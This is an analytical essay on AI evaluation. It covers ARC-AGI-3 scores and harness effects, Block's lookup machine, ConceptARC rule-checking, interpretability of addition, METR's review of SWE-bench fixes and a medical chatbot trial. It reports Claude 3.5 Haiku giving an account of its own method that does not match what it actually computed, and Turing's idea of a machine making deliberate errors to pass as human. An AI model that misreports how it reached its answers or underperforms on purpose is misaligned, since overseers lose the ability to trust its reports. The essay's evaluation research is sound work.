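The table shows the main scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The provider adapter uses a company's own tools for managing a model's memory.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
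| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not labelled |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not labelled |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not labelled |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not labelled |

The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't separate scores from the two harnesses. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the adapter run, so the other scores above 97% may also come from adapters. Until the foundation labels them, they can't be compared with the 62.7%.

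Even the standard harness changed slightly during the year. Shortly before Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite models to leave notes for themselves, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

The set has only 55 games, so a perfect score doesn't rule out failures on similar games. If the games were a random sample from a larger collection, GPT-6.2 could still fail up to about 5% of that collection, by the rule of three.

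### What the harness contributed

The standard harness keeps a model's written replies from turn to turn but discards its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids, and people need around 50 actions to complete some levels.

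OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one action to the next and, when the conversation got too long, received a summary of the older part. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The model itself was the same, so new training can't explain the difference. The very low scores from earlier in the year may therefore have been due partly to lost memory, and the rise since March probably overstates how much the models' ability to learn improved.

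GPT-6 Astra's scores show the same effect. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% whatever its reasoning effort. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort. It did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the written reply, which the harness keeps.

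*Which score is fairer?* ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with nothing more. OpenAI prefers the settings that its customers use. The adapter seems to allow a closer comparison with people, because human testers could remember what they had just been thinking. But models should be compared with each other on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. When neither model uses the adapter, the increase is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

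Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that a specially designed harness can contain its designers' solution to a certain kind of game. This objection applies less to the adapter's two changes, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, are settings that any developer can turn on and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

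### Efficient learners or practised players?

One explanation for the high scores is that the newest models are very good at learning unfamiliar games. The semi-private games weren't public, and with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after the systems could solve the games. Astra's notes also suggest that it was learning. It kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. In a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, extended the program as new dangers appeared, and checked its predictions against what happened.

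These notes are a clear improvement on what earlier models did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes replays in which the models often noticed what an action did without grasping the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, then failed the second level, where the theory no longer worked. A test with only one level would have counted this as a success. Researchers have looked for similar false successes in ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, by asking models to state the rules they used.

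The other explanation is that playing ARC-style games has become a skill developers can train. This would be another case of training on the test task, which keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent. The foundation believes this happened with the earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. A model can generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning. After it repeats this cycle through millions of puzzles, the secret ones are no longer very unfamiliar to it.

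The foundation's evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning included green for 3 and magenta for 6, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This strongly suggests that Gemini 3's training included a lot of ARC material. It doesn't show how much that material helped, or that anyone trained GPT-6 Astra on imitations of the newer games.

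Scores on different versions of ARC-AGI also suggest that skill at one format may not carry over to the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on those of ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A model with a broad ability to learn unfamiliar tasks should have done better on the games. However, the games also require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles don't, so a model that lacks either could fail them even if it reasons well about new puzzles.

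Astra's score of 96.7% on the games, with the adapter but with reasoning switched off, is harder to interpret. The technical report attributes the success of o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI-1 to their reasoning during the test, and says that language models without it can't handle truly new tasks. Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies, or its training may have already taught it most of what such games require, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

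In a February 2026 post quoted in a Hacker News thread with the user intenex, Chollet predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year and that scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted it, as they had with ARC-AGI-2. The rapid rise in scores fits that prediction, but it would also fit a rapid improvement in general learning ability.

ARC Prize leans towards the more favourable explanation. It calls Astra a "step-function change" and sees the result as meaningful progress towards generalization. But it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

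Both explanations could be partly right. Someone who has played hundreds of video games will learn the next one faster than someone who has played none, and we would still say that they learned it. Practice on imitation games could teach a model to explore, form a theory and drop the theory when it fails, which would be useful far beyond ARC-AGI-3. Or it could mainly teach the model what designers of such games tend to do, such as introducing one new rule per level. The results so far are good evidence that the best models, with their memory intact, can learn new games of this type in fewer moves than most people, but weaker evidence about how those models would handle other unfamiliar tasks.

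### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct experiment would be to take an open model that does badly on ARC-AGI-3, train it on many artificial games, and test it on the private ones with the same harness as before. A jump from 3% to 90% would show that training can produce a high score. Researchers should then test the model on unfamiliar tasks of a completely different type. If it improved on those too, that would suggest the practice had taught it to learn, while improvement on the games alone would suggest a narrow skill. Hardt's group did something similar with multiple-choice benchmarks and found that equal practice removed most of the newer models' lead.

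Testers could also change the format without making the games harder. They might replace the square grid with a description in words or a network of connected points, and give the game new controls. A general learner should need only a few more actions, whereas a model that depended on the usual format would do much worse. People would have to play both versions too, to check that the new format isn't harder.

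The number of actions a model takes on its first attempt can also suggest whether it learned the game by exploring. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* compares the fewest actions that a player needs once they know a game with the fewest that anyone needed on a first attempt. The difference is roughly the number of actions that exploration takes. If a model regularly played new games almost as efficiently as someone who already knew them, it must have learned the rules some other way. It might have inferred them from the first screen, but it might also have seen very similar games, or even the same ones. Reversing a rule that the screen seems to suggest would help to separate these cases. A model that had learned to expect the usual rule would waste actions following it, while a careful learner would quickly notice the change.

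Checking for leaks is easier in principle. The foundation has shown another 55 games only to a few trusted partners, and a model that had seen the semi-private games should do worse on those 55. The foundation also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, but this check is hard to use at the moment. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Testers can't tell whether a gap is small enough to suggest a leak unless they know how large it should be for a model that has seen neither set.

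The foundation's remedy is to release a new version about once a year. Developers haven't yet had time to target the new format, so the first scores after a release are the best evidence of how models handle novelty. But those scores are also the most likely to suffer from an unsuitable harness, as they did in spring 2026. To get a fair first measurement, testers would have to try several general-purpose harnesses before developers had time to train on the new format.

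## Does it matter how a system produces its correct answers?

When Claude Opus 4.7 cleared one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game with a false theory of the rules, its result on that level didn't reveal the mistake. Evaluators disagree about how much such cases should worry them. Some think correct outputs over a wide enough range of inputs are all anyone can reasonably ask for. Others think a claim about reasoning or understanding is partly a claim about how the system produces its outputs, so evaluators have to investigate that too.

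### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too unclear to answer, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people know today, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

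Turing realised that a machine might think very differently from people and lose the imitation game for that reason. He called this a strong objection but said it needn't trouble anyone if a machine could play well. Passing is therefore meant to be enough to count as thinking, but a machine could fail and still be able to think.

Turing's imitation game rewards resemblance to a person, which is not the same as skill. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Someone who forgot to carry from the tens column would make this mistake. Later in the paper, Turing suggests that a machine built for the game should get some arithmetic wrong on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The same wrong answer would fail a skill test, but a skill test, like the game, ignores how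 the system produced the answer.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence. He first improved the behavioural view of intelligence by removing the human judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced. Under the improved definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

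Block then points out that people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. In principle, a huge team of programmers could list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on for an hour.

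This machine has the capacity the definition requires, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun beforehand. He concludes that no pattern of actual or possible outputs is enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess. Block accepts that beings whose minds work quite differently from ours, such as Martians, could be intelligent. He excludes only certain processes, such as looking up replies that someone else wrote.

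People often describe Block's example as a knockdown objection to the Turing test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. But *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, without considering its inner processes. For instance, the machine can't discuss this morning's news. Block had already answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss the news either, so the programmers could make the machine imitate one.

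### Could the machine exist?

A more common reply is that the list would be impossibly long. Block himself quotes a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences for an hour's conversation, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest test that such a machine could pass. Ignoring the time that signals need to travel, it is

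log₂(storage in bits) / (bits of conversation per second).

The logarithm appears because each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations to store. Shieber puts speech at 200 words a minute and five bits a word, or about 16.7 bits per second. He generously assumes that every Planck volume in the universe, each far smaller than an atomic nucleus, can store one bit. That gives about 2⁶¹⁰ bits of storage, enough for conversations of about 610 bits, which last about 37 seconds.

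Even this limit is too high, because a machine as big as the universe would take billions of years to fetch a reply. When Shieber requires a signal to cross the storage within the time of the test, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre and a radius of one mile, it is under six seconds. Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds, so better technology would hardly help.

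Block had anticipated this kind of reply. His point was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. If defenders of the Turing test add that an intelligent system must manage without an astronomically large list, they are setting a condition on its inner workings, which is what Block wanted them to admit. He also suggested that a smaller list with a few conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary person, since people get bored and stop listening.

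Block is right that sensible outputs don't logically guarantee intelligence, and Shieber, who addresses a different question, is right that in the real universe a long enough test rules out a machine that merely recites stored conversations. In a shorter article, Shieber tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that a Turing test can reveal the extra conditions critics demand, even though passing it doesn't logically entail intelligence.

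Whether a lookup table could explain a perfect score on a skill test depends largely on the number of possible questions. A table of all 100 million sums of two numbers up to 9,999 needs about 15 bits per answer, or less than 200 megabytes in total, which fits easily on a phone. A system could therefore get a perfect score on the addition test by looking up every answer. With numbers of up to 20 digits there are 10⁴⁰ pairs, and no computer could store all the answers, so a tester can rule out a complete table by using longer numbers.

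However, testing with longer numbers doesn't rule out every method between a lookup table and a fully general one. The system could still be using a shortcut, such as looking only one column ahead for a carry, and the tester has to choose inputs more cleverly to detect it.

### What Pfungst found out about Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany, seemed able to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise the composers of musical pieces, tapping out his answers with a hoof. As Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, people first suspected that the trainer was giving him signals. But Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

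The psychologist Oscar Pfungst tried other changes. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Neither change should stop a horse from adding, but either could keep it from seeing a sign to stop tapping. By 1907 Pfungst had concluded that Hans was reading tiny changes in expression that people made without knowing it. Pfungst couldn't fully suppress his own.

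Removing the trainer had been a reasonable control, but it tested only for signals from him, and the other questioners also knew the answers. Pfungst succeeded because he chose situations in which the two explanations predicted different outputs. From Hans's behavior alone, he learned enough to predict that Hans would fail any question, however easy, if nobody in sight knew the answer, though he didn't learn how Hans's brain picked out the signals. Even a perfect success rate with questioners who knew the answers could not have supported that prediction.

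Psychologists have also learned about mental processes from features of behaviour other than right and wrong answers. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, describes a 1971 experiment by Shepard and Metzler in which people judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Their answers took about one second longer for every 60 degrees between the two views. This strongly suggests that they were turning the object in their minds. A record of right and wrong answers alone would not have shown this.

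Konigsberg uses this history to argue that AI evaluation needs a change like psychology's move away from behaviourism, the doctrine that only observable behaviour counts as scientific evidence. He accepts that behaviour is indispensable but thinks it can't show by itself that a system reasons or understands. His example is more clearly an argument against counting only correct answers than against input-output testing, because response times are themselves behaviour. Sato's study of multiplication, for example, used only the models' answers, but the pattern of errors suggested that larger models were calculating and sometimes making mistakes.

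### Right answers with the wrong rule

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute used another kind of output, the models' own descriptions of what they were doing. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy ARC-style puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models received the grids as numbers representing colours. They had to produce the correct output grid and state the rule in words.

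The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong output grid. In another puzzle, with overlapping shapes, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the stack as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule gave the right answer, but it would fail if the bottom shape filled the largest share of its rectangle.

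The table shows results for models that could also run code. The last three columns cover only the puzzles with correct output grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

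So o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but it more often used a rule the designers hadn't intended. The human figure of 91.1% is uncertain because it leaves out about 19% of people's correct grids, mostly because the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those grids came from the intended rule, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the table shows.

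People saw coloured pictures, so they had no number codes to exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they saw numbers. They mainly object to the assumption that a high score on the number version shows humanlike abstraction, and the models' rules are good evidence against that assumption.

They also ran a small experiment in Pfungst's style, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "@" in the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The puzzles' rules stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. This suggests that the model partly depended on the usual digits, but it doesn't show whether the model was exploiting their numerical order or was just less practised at reading grids of punctuation marks.

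Scores can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 produced the correct grid only 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. Much of the models' difficulty was visual, since they often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

#### Applying one rule ten times

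A model that has found the general rule should be able to apply it to more than one new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had either fully mastered each puzzle's rule or not understood it at all, those two percentages would be about equal. If it had the same 63% chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. The results lie between these extremes, so the model seems to have had a dependable method for some puzzles and a partial or error-prone one for many others. A single test grid per puzzle would not have distinguished between them. The model may still have had the right rule for some of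 the other 77% of puzzles, because one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong.

The number of examples may also have mattered. The researchers trained a much smaller model from scratch on three examples per puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%. Three examples may often fit several rules, even when a person would find one of them obvious.

### Does a stated rule describe the real process?

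Beger and colleagues found that when the puzzles were in text, the models' rules matched their output grids, including incorrect ones, in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for how the models reached their answers.

A model's stated rule is fairly weak evidence of how it reached its answer, because a rule can describe an answer accurately without having produced it. A student who copies 95 from a neighbour can still explain how to add 36 and 59. When the researchers ran three models three times on 48 puzzles, the stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A stated rule may therefore reflect one attempt rather than a settled strategy. In the essay, Mitchell calls such rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation.

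### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Comparing a model's explanation with what happens inside it requires tracing its calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this by building an approximate copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from units called features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

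When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two main parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, as features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums of around 92. The other worked out the last digit, as a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to features for sums ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

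The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it would give the same answer, but the graph showed a different method. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add as a by-product of learning to predict text.

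In this experiment, the model answered the sum at once. A model that writes out its working first can use what it has written, so its explanation may be part of how it reaches the answer. But the experiment shows that a model's account of its method can be clear, consistent with its answer and still wrong, so the match between rules and grids in ConceptARC isn't enough to establish how the models solved the puzzles.

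#### What the method predicts about other sums

Knowing how a model adds gives some idea of which sums it will get wrong, which an average score does not. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model uses only the two routes. If its estimate for 36 + 59 is 89 instead of 92, it will answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, and be wrong by ten. The last digit should nearly always be right, so the model's errors should usually be multiples of ten.

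A model that uses the school method but sometimes forgets to carry would also answer 85. Forgetting to carry can't cause a mistake on 32 + 53, where there is nothing to carry, but a bad estimate could still change the correct answer of 85 to 75 or 95. A tester could therefore check the explanation with a few hundred sums that need no carrying, without looking inside the model again.

The two methods also differ in how well they extend to longer numbers. The estimate must be within five of the true sum, whatever its size. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum of 95, but only about 0.05% for a sum of 9,500. A model with just these two routes would soon fail on longer numbers, while the school method works for any length. If a model relies on rough estimates, a high score on two-digit sums is a poor reason to trust it with four-digit ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku may well use additional routes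 for longer numbers, so this prediction would need to be tested on that model.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the last-digit features were also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model had to predict the year a journal volume was published, which it could work out from the volume number and the year the journal began. A fault in the feature for 6 and 9 might therefore also cause wrong dates in citations. Someone who had seen only the model's score on a list of sums would have no reason to connect those wrong dates with a fault in addition.

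### The limits of looking inside

Tracing can supply knowledge about a model's structure that the impossibility theorem for finite tests assumes the tester lacks, but at present only in fragments. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so whether the model adds 4,321 and 3,000 in the same way remains untested.

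Finding a pattern inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read each puzzle's examples. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar activity than two that required different operations 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, the figure was 65%.

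The figure fell only to 72% when the researchers compared puzzles of similar appearance, so the model seems to represent what it has to do to a grid, not just how the grid looks. The researchers say their evidence is only correlational, because they haven't changed the model's internal activity to see whether its answers change. In the addition study, Anthropic's researchers did alter features and check the effect on the output.

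Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, acknowledged in December 2026 that it has proved difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. This weakens the case for replacing behavioural tests with studies of mechanism. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, argues that there are hard limits to what behaviour can reveal about intelligence, and that researchers should stop chasing high scores and uncover the mechanisms. He is right about the limits, as Block's machine shows. But researchers can rarely uncover a whole mechanism, and they need behavioural tests to find out whether a partial account predicts anything. The two kinds of evidence work best together. Researchers can use a graph to choose which sums to try, then use the model's answers to check whether the graph was right.

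### The case for caring only about outputs

A system's mechanism can affect users only through its outputs, so two systems that gave the same outputs on every input a user might send would be equally useful to that user. If a model gives a shopkeeper the right total every time, it makes no difference to the shopkeeper whether the model carries digits or combines an estimate of the total with its last digit. Most people who use a calculator don't know how it works, and the calculator is no less useful to them. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

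Requiring a system to use a particular mechanism could lead evaluators to reject a better method because it is unfamiliar. In ConceptARC, the intended rule is the one a human designer had in mind. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar ways of reasoning may be desirable, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences.

Defenders of behavioural evidence can also point out, as Turing did, that we judge other people by what they say and do. Konigsberg replies that we also know other people have brains and bodies like ours and learned in much the same way as we did, which helps justify inferring how they think from what they do. With a language model, we have little besides the outputs to justify that inference. This is a good reply to the claim that a model understands arithmetic, but it doesn't affect the weaker claim that the model's totals are usually right.

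The practical argument gets weaker as users move away from the tested cases. A shopkeeper who has checked hundreds of the model's two-digit sums has good evidence about the next one, whatever method the model uses. If the shop's totals later reach four digits, the earlier checks may no longer apply, and the shopkeeper will have to test again or find out how the model adds.

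## Do test scores predict performance in real use?

If a model scored 94% on an addition test, a shopkeeper can check how well that score matches its accuracy in the shop by counting the mistakes in a month of its totals. The result would be criterion evidence, the part of construct validity that compares a test score with an outcome people care about. The comparison makes sense only if the same system produced both results and the real task resembles the tested one.

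A score can be a bad predictor in two ways. Its level may be wrong, for example if the model gets only 80% of the shop's totals right. As Hardt argues in defence of benchmarks, this does little harm to someone who only needs to pick the best model. But the ranking may also be wrong. If a model that scores 97% on the test makes more mistakes in the shop than one that scores 94%, anyone who chooses by score will pick the worse model.

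### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source software projects. The model gets the project's code and has to fix the problem, and the fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, the maintainers would also read the proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the main code.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval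 rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Some were badly styled or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the reported problem at all.

METR's margin of error of about five points understates the uncertainty in the gap, because it treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human fixes, the true figure could be between about 55% and 81%, so the adjusted score of 50% in the example could be between 42% and 62%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old fixes. Without adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

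The models' ranking by test score was only partly reliable. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the study's 95 problems, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes them. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems, and AI developers have since begun to ask for good style explicitly. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode, its instructions included "The goal is clean, mergeable code." Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version, compared with 60.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI published no score for Astra without the instructions, so their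 effect is unknown. The models in METR's study date from 2024 and 2025, and maintainers may accept more of the code that newer models write.

Human review isn't a perfect standard either. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), code reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation, if it had passed its automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers gave a lower rating if an AI had written the change and 21 gave a higher one. Some of this caution may be sensible, but because real maintainers often know who wrote a change, it could lead them to reject AI code more often than METR's maintainers did.

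Automatic tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, projects often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works just as well. This seems to have mattered little in METR's study. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem.

### Do developers work faster?

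A developer may take longer to produce a merged fix with AI than without it. In an early-2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Most people, including METR's researchers, had expected a speed-up because the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

METR (2026) tried to measure the effect again with newer tools but could not get reliable data. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably included many who would have gained most from it, so the raw data likely understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models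 seem to speed developers up appreciably.

A higher benchmark score was therefore a reasonable sign that the tools were improving. But in early 2025 the score could not show whether the tools already saved time, which a company deciding whether to buy them needed to know.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people who feel ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

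The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly web search. Each participant read a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version of the study in which GPT-4o played the patient.

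| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right course of action no more often than people without one, and they were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

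Information got lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important symptoms, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct.

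The models were sometimes at fault too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users could have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. Simulated patients predicted those results little better. They did better than real people and named the right conditions in different scenarios.

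The scoring may exaggerate the drop somewhat. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They also weren't really ill, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but exam scores can't measure this, because an exam question already contains everything the model needs.

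Users with more medical knowledge may benefit much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 34 medical students who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. The models and cases differed from those in Bean and colleagues' study, so medical training may not explain all of the difference between the two results. Still, a medical student knows which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits them.

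### Judging research proposals

Experts sometimes have to choose between options long before anyone can know which was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

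Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore limited the benchmark to the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence and after discussion.

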